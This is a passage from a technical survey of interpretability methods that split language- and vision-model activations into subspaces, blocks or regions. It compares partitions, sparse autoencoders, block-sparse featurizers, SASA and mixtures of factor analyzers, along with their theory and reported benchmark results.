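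The ordinary dot product may still have a special role. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the loss doesn't require it. The architecture also restricts *A*, because the weights around the residual stream can absorb a rotation, but RMSNorm prevents them from absorbing an arbitrary stretch in the same way. So ordinary angles inside the network may matter even if the final scores don't determine them.

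*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. A right angle between subspaces is a fact about the model if only representations related by a rotation count as the same, but not if any invertible map is allowed, because such maps can change angles.

*ConceptBasis* points out that a rotation preserves all angles, so learning one can't reduce the overlap between two concept directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), concepts that often occur together in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had very similar directions. Adding a penalty during training can push such directions towards perpendicular, but too strong a penalty probably produces random perpendicular directions that no longer match the concepts. Saha and colleagues' language-model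 tests suggest that keeping right angles may do little harm in practice.

### Regions instead of directions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes, based on a study of the image model DINOv2, that concepts may be regions around landmark points rather than directions. An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so its weighted average of the value vectors always lies inside the shape whose corners are those vectors. With three value vectors, the shape is a triangle.

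A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so an activation is the sum of one point from each head's shape. The set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum of the shapes. One shape might have animals as its corners and another colors, and the activation for a brown rabbit would be the sum of a point near "rabbit" and a point near "brown".

Fel and colleagues found that about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. Straight lines between activations also tended to leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighboring activations stayed inside it. They present the idea as a working hypothesis, and the evidence comes from one image model.

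If the hypothesis is right, pushing an activation further along a direction should stop helping once it reaches the landmark. It would also be impossible in general to recover the separate shapes from their sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. The hexagon alone doesn't show whether it came from three heads with two landmarks each or two heads with three each. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the output of each head to settle such cases.

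### What activations alone can't settle

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general limit. Suppose independent variables *z* with a probability density generate the data. There are infinitely many invertible functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but each coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z*. Someone who sees only the data can't tell whether *z* or *f*(*z*) produced them.

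For two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, *f* can be a rotation by 45 degrees. That rotation doesn't work for two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, because it would turn the square they fill into a diamond. Instead, *f* can transform each variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and map each coordinate back to the range from 0 to 1. The result fills the same square evenly, and each new coordinate mixes both old ones.

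The theorem covers arbitrary data and allows nonlinear functions. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, real data may have structure that favors the right answer. A method still has to make assumptions that match this structure, and the methods here make different ones:

| Method | What narrows down the answer |
|---|---|
| Neurons or coordinate blocks | The architecture or training ties features to the given axes |
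| PCA | Features have perpendicular directions and different variances |
| ICA | Activations are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources |
| NDM | Perpendicular blocks exist in which activations lie close together |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only a few features are active at once |
| DAS | A program with named variables supplies the labels |

ICA has a uniqueness proof under its assumptions, while NDM has only a heuristic argument and experiments.

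Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Huang and Hahn had a similar problem when they used known circuits to choose NDM's settings.

In tests of variational autoencoders, which turn each image into a random sample around an average vector, stronger training penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples. But researchers normally use the average vectors as the representation, and for most methods the total correlation of these vectors went up.

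### Why a low estimate doesn't prove independence

If a method's assumptions are uncertain, one would like to check directly whether its blocks are independent. The nearest-neighbor estimator that Huang and Hahn use, known as KSG after its three inventors, works roughly like this:

1. For each of *N* activations, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbor, taking both blocks together.
2. Count how many activations lie within that distance in the first block alone (*n*₁) and in the second block alone (*n*₂).
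3. Average log(*kN*/(*n*₁*n*₂)) over all activations.

If the blocks are independent, *n*₁*n*₂ is about *kN* and the estimate is near zero. If one block is a copy of the other, both counts are about *k* and the estimate is about log(*N*/*k*), which is its maximum. With 100,000 activations and *k* = 3, the maximum is about 15 bits. Other methods have a similar limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can't grow faster than the logarithm of *N*.

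Large blocks cause a more serious problem, because the KSG estimate can need an enormous amount of data to get close to the true value. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that the estimate converges as the sample size *N* grows. According to *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023), the error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/(*d*₁ + *d*₂)), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the block sizes. With a million activations, this factor is 0.001 for two single directions, 0.81 for two blocks of 32 dimensions, and 0.95 for two blocks of 128. At this rate, halving the error for the 32-dimensional blocks would take 2⁶⁴ times as much data.

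The error usually makes the estimate too low. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) gives one reason. The estimator draws a box around each activation's nearest neighbors, but if two values are strongly correlated, the neighbors fill only a thin strip of the box. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested the estimator on 500-dimensional data with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The estimates were between 1 and 2.8 bits, and extrapolating to unlimited data didn't fix the problem. Only ten underlying dimensions carried the shared information, so the estimator can fail even when the shared information has far fewer dimensions than the data.

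NDM's merging threshold of 0.04 per dimension also lets blocks share a lot of information. Assuming natural logarithms, two 32-dimensional blocks can share up to 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) without being merged. Two 128-dimensional blocks can share up to 14.8 bits, which is close to the 15.6 bits needed to identify any one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

Huang and Hahn gave similar descriptions to several blocks after layer 4, which suggests that some blocks overlap this way. If two blocks each reveal the current token, they share at least that much information, even if the estimate is lower.

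A high value is good evidence that two blocks depend on each other, but a low value is only weak evidence that they don't, because the large errors are mostly underestimates. Comparing the value for NDM's blocks with the value for coordinate blocks of the same sizes is safer than trusting either alone. The two values can still have different errors, because the error depends on how the activations are distributed, which changes with the rotation.

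## What is gained by letting subspaces overlap or differ by region?

A partition of GPT-2 Small's residual stream can have at most 768 parts, and it uses the same parts for every token. A model that represents thousands of subjects may need more. Some methods therefore let the parts overlap, and others use different parts in different regions of the activation space. These methods lose the exact change of coordinates that an orthogonal matrix provides.

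### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two trained maps. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths *a*₁, *a*₂, …, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction *d*ⱼ of length 1 and adds up the results. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimize the average of

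½‖*h* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active but increases the error. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, a rule called TopK.

A rule like this is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same activation in many ways. For example, three directions in a plane that are 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths doesn't change the activation.

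### Why features split

The penalty is a problem when a feature needs more than one dimension, because it rewards adding redundant directions to the dictionary. Suppose a feature occupies a plane, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can already reconstruct every point in the plane. For the point (0.71, 0.71) and λ = 0.1, the best strengths are 0.61 each, which gives a loss of 0.131. If we add the diagonal direction, a strength of 0.9 on the diagonal alone gives a loss of only 0.095.

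Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the feature's subspace, apart from copies of the original ones, lowers the average loss. They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, λ is small enough, and the strengths are optimal for each input. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

Limiting the number of active directions can have a similar effect. If only one direction may be active and its strength can't be negative, reconstructing every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 32 directions, and halving the error doubles this number. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a feature with *d* dimensions and a limit of *k* < *d* active directions, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to (1/error)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*), provided the feature's values fill some region of its subspace.

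An SAE can break one feature into many directions, which is called feature splitting. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE directions that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation in this set. The SAE can still reconstruct the activation accurately, but someone who studies one direction sees only part of the feature. For their SAE baseline, Huang and Hahn clustered an SAE's directions after training to try to regroup those that belong to the same feature.

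### Blocks of directions

A block-sparse featurizer groups the directions before training. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, motivate this with the concept of a tree, which can vary in height, species and season while remaining a tree. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, model an activation as the sum of a few such concepts, each represented by a point in its own small subspace. Their featurizer works in three steps:

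1. For each of *G* blocks, the encoder computes a vector *z* of *b* numbers.
2. A selection rule keeps the *k* blocks whose vectors are longest and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the numbers in each remaining block by that block's *b* directions and adds everything up.

The length of *z* measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which variety of the concept is present. The numbers in *z* can be negative, because a function like ReLU would cut off part of the subspace. Selection by length treats all directions within a block alike, so the axes inside a block are arbitrary, as they are in a partition. With *b* = 1, the method becomes a TopK SAE whose strengths can be negative.

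In the Grassmannian variant, named after the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, the directions within each block are perpendicular. The encoder projects the activation onto these same directions and multiplies the result by a single learned number γ. A partition is the special case in which γ = 1, the blocks are also perpendicular to one another and together span the whole space, and every block stays active.

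Blocks that aren't perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose two blocks of size 1 have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both features are present with strength 1. The activation is (1.6, 0.8), and its projection onto each direction is 1.6 instead of 1. Setting γ to 0.625 corrects this case, but the featurizer would then output 0.625 for a feature of strength 1 that occurs alone. The "vanilla" variant learns a separate encoder, which can correct some of this interference. A third variant, Group Lasso, replaces the fixed *k* with a threshold. It shortens every block's vector by the same amount and drops the blocks that would shrink to zero.

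Fel and colleagues tested the variants on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. For each shape, they measured the share of the variance in its contribution that a single block reconstructed. The three variants averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while an SAE's single directions averaged 0.53. Fel, Kowal and Byun report that the blocks also did better when the SAE could combine as many directions as a block has. The artificial data fit the method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method works if those assumptions hold.

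### What blocks find in vision models

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because the description lists active blocks instead of individual directions. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while identifying 48 active directions out of 12,288 takes about 449. The total also includes the bits for the values inside the blocks, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

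For the image model DINOv3, Grassmannian blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. The vanilla variant did best with one to three dimensions, so single directions were best in some settings. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the best block size are small. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks effectively used about three on average.

The method also gave a new account of how the image model InceptionV1 detects curves. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of angles. SAE features had filled some of the gaps between these neurons but divided the angles in the same way. The method found a single 16-dimensional block that stayed active at every angle. As the curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variance in the block's contribution came from a pattern that repeats once per turn, 18% from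 one that repeats twice, and 12% from one that repeats three times. The second pattern explains why some of the known neurons respond the same way after the curve turns 180 degrees.

Fel and colleagues looked for blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and found a block whose length followed the brightness of the scene, regardless of the object. With thousands of blocks to choose from, a good match on one object could be chance, but a match across twelve is less likely to be.

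They also changed the output of SDXL, an image generator, by setting a "pretzel" block to values it had taken on other inputs, which produced pretzels of different shapes. For this experiment, they report examples but no scores comparing the method with an SAE. They suspect that block sparsity in its present form doesn't suit language, where concepts may be hierarchical or change over time.

### Features still split across blocks

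*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) tested the Grassmannian variant on a harder artificial dataset with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes, with four active at a time. The trained model had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four per input.

On average, the best-matching block recovered 0.77 of each feature's variance. A single SAE direction recovered 0.36, and clustering SAE directions after training raised this to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the clustered score fell to 0.59, while the block score stayed at 0.77.

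Even in these favorable conditions, some features split, usually across two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. The features that split varied with the random seed, and each feature fit into one block in at least one of the ten runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and keeping eight blocks per input instead of four made every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a new selection rule, Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks come to overlap strongly during training, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. The rule raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90. It also makes blocks that are active together closer to perpendicular, as in a partition,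 although blocks in the dictionary as a whole can still overlap.

Block size remained a problem because a three-dimensional block could combine up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions under four different selection rules, and all four failed. Under the standard rule, for example, the larger blocks usually had longer vectors and crowded out the smaller ones. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but training didn't find it. NDM avoids this competition because all its blocks stay active.

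In real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. The separation was therefore less clean than in artificial data.

### Guiding blocks with object labels

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, November 2026) used labelled objects in photographs to reduce this spreading. The method initialized one block per object category from the main directions of that category's activations. Training then rewarded a chosen block for responding where the object is and for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings.

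With 4,096 blocks on DINOv3, label guidance raised the average share of this difference that the chosen block reconstructed from 21.4% to 42.8%, so more than half still lay outside that block. Guidance also lowered the variance explained by the whole featurizer from 80.4% to 76.9%.

To test interpretability, they trained models with 75 blocks and had a language model compare pairs of image regions that activated the same block most strongly. It found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs with guidance and 59.9% without. Adding the same object losses to an ordinary block-sparse featurizer gave 67.9%, so the starting directions and the adjustment of the losses during training mattered too. But a direction can look more consistent in its strongest examples than it is overall, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

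In a second test, not limited to the strongest examples, Chang and Krutsylo withheld some categories from the guidance, then chose the best block for each and measured how often it detected the object. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, these blocks detected 66.1% of the objects, compared with 57.2% for the unguided featurizer. Guidance therefore also improves detection for unlabelled categories, but by less than for labelled ones.

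### Blocks in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers told a robot to pick up one object, then edited as few features as possible to make it reach for another. They compared the effect on new scenes with that of patching the whole activations of the same tokens:

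| Activations edited | Blocks needed | Share of the full effect | SAE features needed | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token that controls movement | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits in two of the three cases, but each block has three dimensions. The 20.4 blocks for the image cover up to 61 dimensions, while the SAE needed about 36 and had a larger effect. Blocks did better when the researchers edited the word and let the robot finish the task. The robot put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE features.

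The researchers also found a block that was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. They used it to select 1.38% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data and excluded these from the training loss. The retrained robot took 12.9 seconds to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp instead of 3.1, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 14.3 seconds instead of 1.9. They didn't try selecting the data with an SAE feature, so the result doesn't show that a block was necessary.

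### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models, called a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). It also keeps the blocks with the longest vectors. For each block, it adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the singular values of the reconstruction map *W* = *DE*, the product of the block's decoder and encoder. The penalty shrinks directions that contribute little, so a block can use fewer dimensions than its maximum.

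They prove that training can recover a feature's subspace under these conditions:

- There is only one feature, with no noise.
- Its values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius *t* in a subspace of *d* ≥ 2 dimensions.
- Only one block is active per input, and it has at least *d* dimensions.
- The penalty weight λ is between 0 and *t*²/*d*.

Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses a single block for almost all inputs, and that block's map spans exactly the feature's subspace. If the feature were split between two blocks, both would need all *d* directions, which would raise the total penalty without reducing the error enough to compensate.

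The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. With *t* = 1, *d* = 2 and λ = 0.1, the best block returns every point at 90% of its true length. The result also depends on the feature's values being evenly spread. If the feature had only the four values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two one-dimensional blocks would reach the same loss as one two-dimensional block. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover several features at once, which is the case these methods are meant to handle.

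Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six dimensions and kept 20 per token. All the dictionaries had 24,576 directions, which is 32 times the number of dimensions. The table shows the best SAE result for each measure:

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
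| Average absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as the weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption means that a feature's main directions are inactive while other directions represent it. For instance, a direction for words that start with S might be inactive on "short" because a direction for that word already contains the information. The comparison for concept families gives SASA an advantage because it scores a whole block against single SAE directions. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks to two dimensions, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best SAE. The test of family members is fairer because both methods could use up to six directions.

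Descriptions may score lower because some blocks hold several features. One GPT-2 block, for example, responded to days, months, years and seasons. These occupied different regions of the block, but a single description has to cover them all.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the blocks affect Mistral-7B's predictions. In prompts where the next word should be a month, removing the month block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace had no visible effect. The block therefore matters for predicting months, but other parts of the activation also contribute.

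### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A different approach gives each region of the activation space its own subspace. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which assumes that each activation comes from one of *K* regions:

*x* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + noise.

Here μₖ is the center of region *k*, the columns of *W*ₖ are its local directions, and *z* holds the activation's coordinates along them. Each region is a Gaussian cloud elongated along its local directions. Training adjusts the centers, directions and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

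The mixture then gives each activation a probability of belonging to each region. For example, if two equally common regions in one dimension have centers at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, an activation at 1 belongs to the first with probability 0.98. A region's center and a local offset usually describe most of the activation. One region in Llama covered uses of the word "National", and its local directions distinguished contexts such as sports leagues and government bodies. The local directions are again determined only up to a rotation.

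Measured by total length, 96% of an MFA decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% of an SAE decomposition. These percentages partly reflect different tests, because annotators judged MFA's local offsets by comparing texts within a region, while a language model judged whether published descriptions of the SAE features fitted the text.

Shafran and colleagues also tested MFA on two benchmark tasks for locating causal variables. The variables were facts about entities in RAVEL and the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. For both MFA and SAEs, they used desiderata-based masking (DBM) to learn from labels which components to patch. The table also shows DBM's published scores as a separate baseline.

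| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
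| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat SAEs on all eight variables, but DAS, which also uses labels, was better on six. MFA also did worse than PCA on answer position in Llama. In Gemma, using only the centers barely changed the scores for facts about entities but lowered the score for answer position from 80% to 39%. Facts about entities seem to depend on which region an activation is in, while answer position seems to depend on where it lies within a region.

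To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved its activation part of the way towards a region's center. They scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma, and about a third higher at one of the two Llama layers tested but not the other. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than this method, as did ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns from labelled examples.

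The main weakness of a mixture is that it treats an activation as a member of one region, not as a sum of several features. If a network could combine any of 100 topics with any of 1,000 words, a mixture might need up to 100,000 regions, whereas separate parts for topic and word would need only 1,100 values in total. In Fel and colleagues' artificial data, where activations are sums, MFA recovered only 0.38 of the variance per feature. Summing the contributions of the learned subspaces instead of averaging them raised this to 0.88, but the result is no longer a proper mixture model.

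### Comparison with a partition

None of these studies compares its method with NDM, so the table mainly compares how the methods work:

| Method | Parts available | Parts used per input | Reconstruction | Interference | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition (NDM) | At most one per dimension | All | Exact | None between projections, though their values can be dependent | Starting block size, merging threshold and schedule |
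| SAE | Any number of directions | A few | Approximate | Between directions that aren't perpendicular | Dictionary size and sparsity |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Any number of blocks | A few | Approximate | Between blocks that aren't perpendicular | Number and size of blocks, sparsity |
| SASA | Any number of blocks | A few | Approximate | Between blocks that aren't perpendicular | The same, plus the penalty on each block |
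| MFA | Any number of regions | Usually one | Approximate | Regions compete to explain an activation, and combined features may need new ones | Number of regions and local directions |

The reconstruction error also complicates patching. In a partition, everything outside the patched block belongs to other blocks that a researcher can inspect. With the other methods, some of the activation belongs to no part, such as the roughly 20% of variance that Chang and Krutsylo's unguided featurizer did not reconstruct in DINOv3. A researcher can leave this remainder in place and change only the chosen part. But the model may still use information in the remainder, and if the parts overlap, the change also alters the encoder's output for the others.
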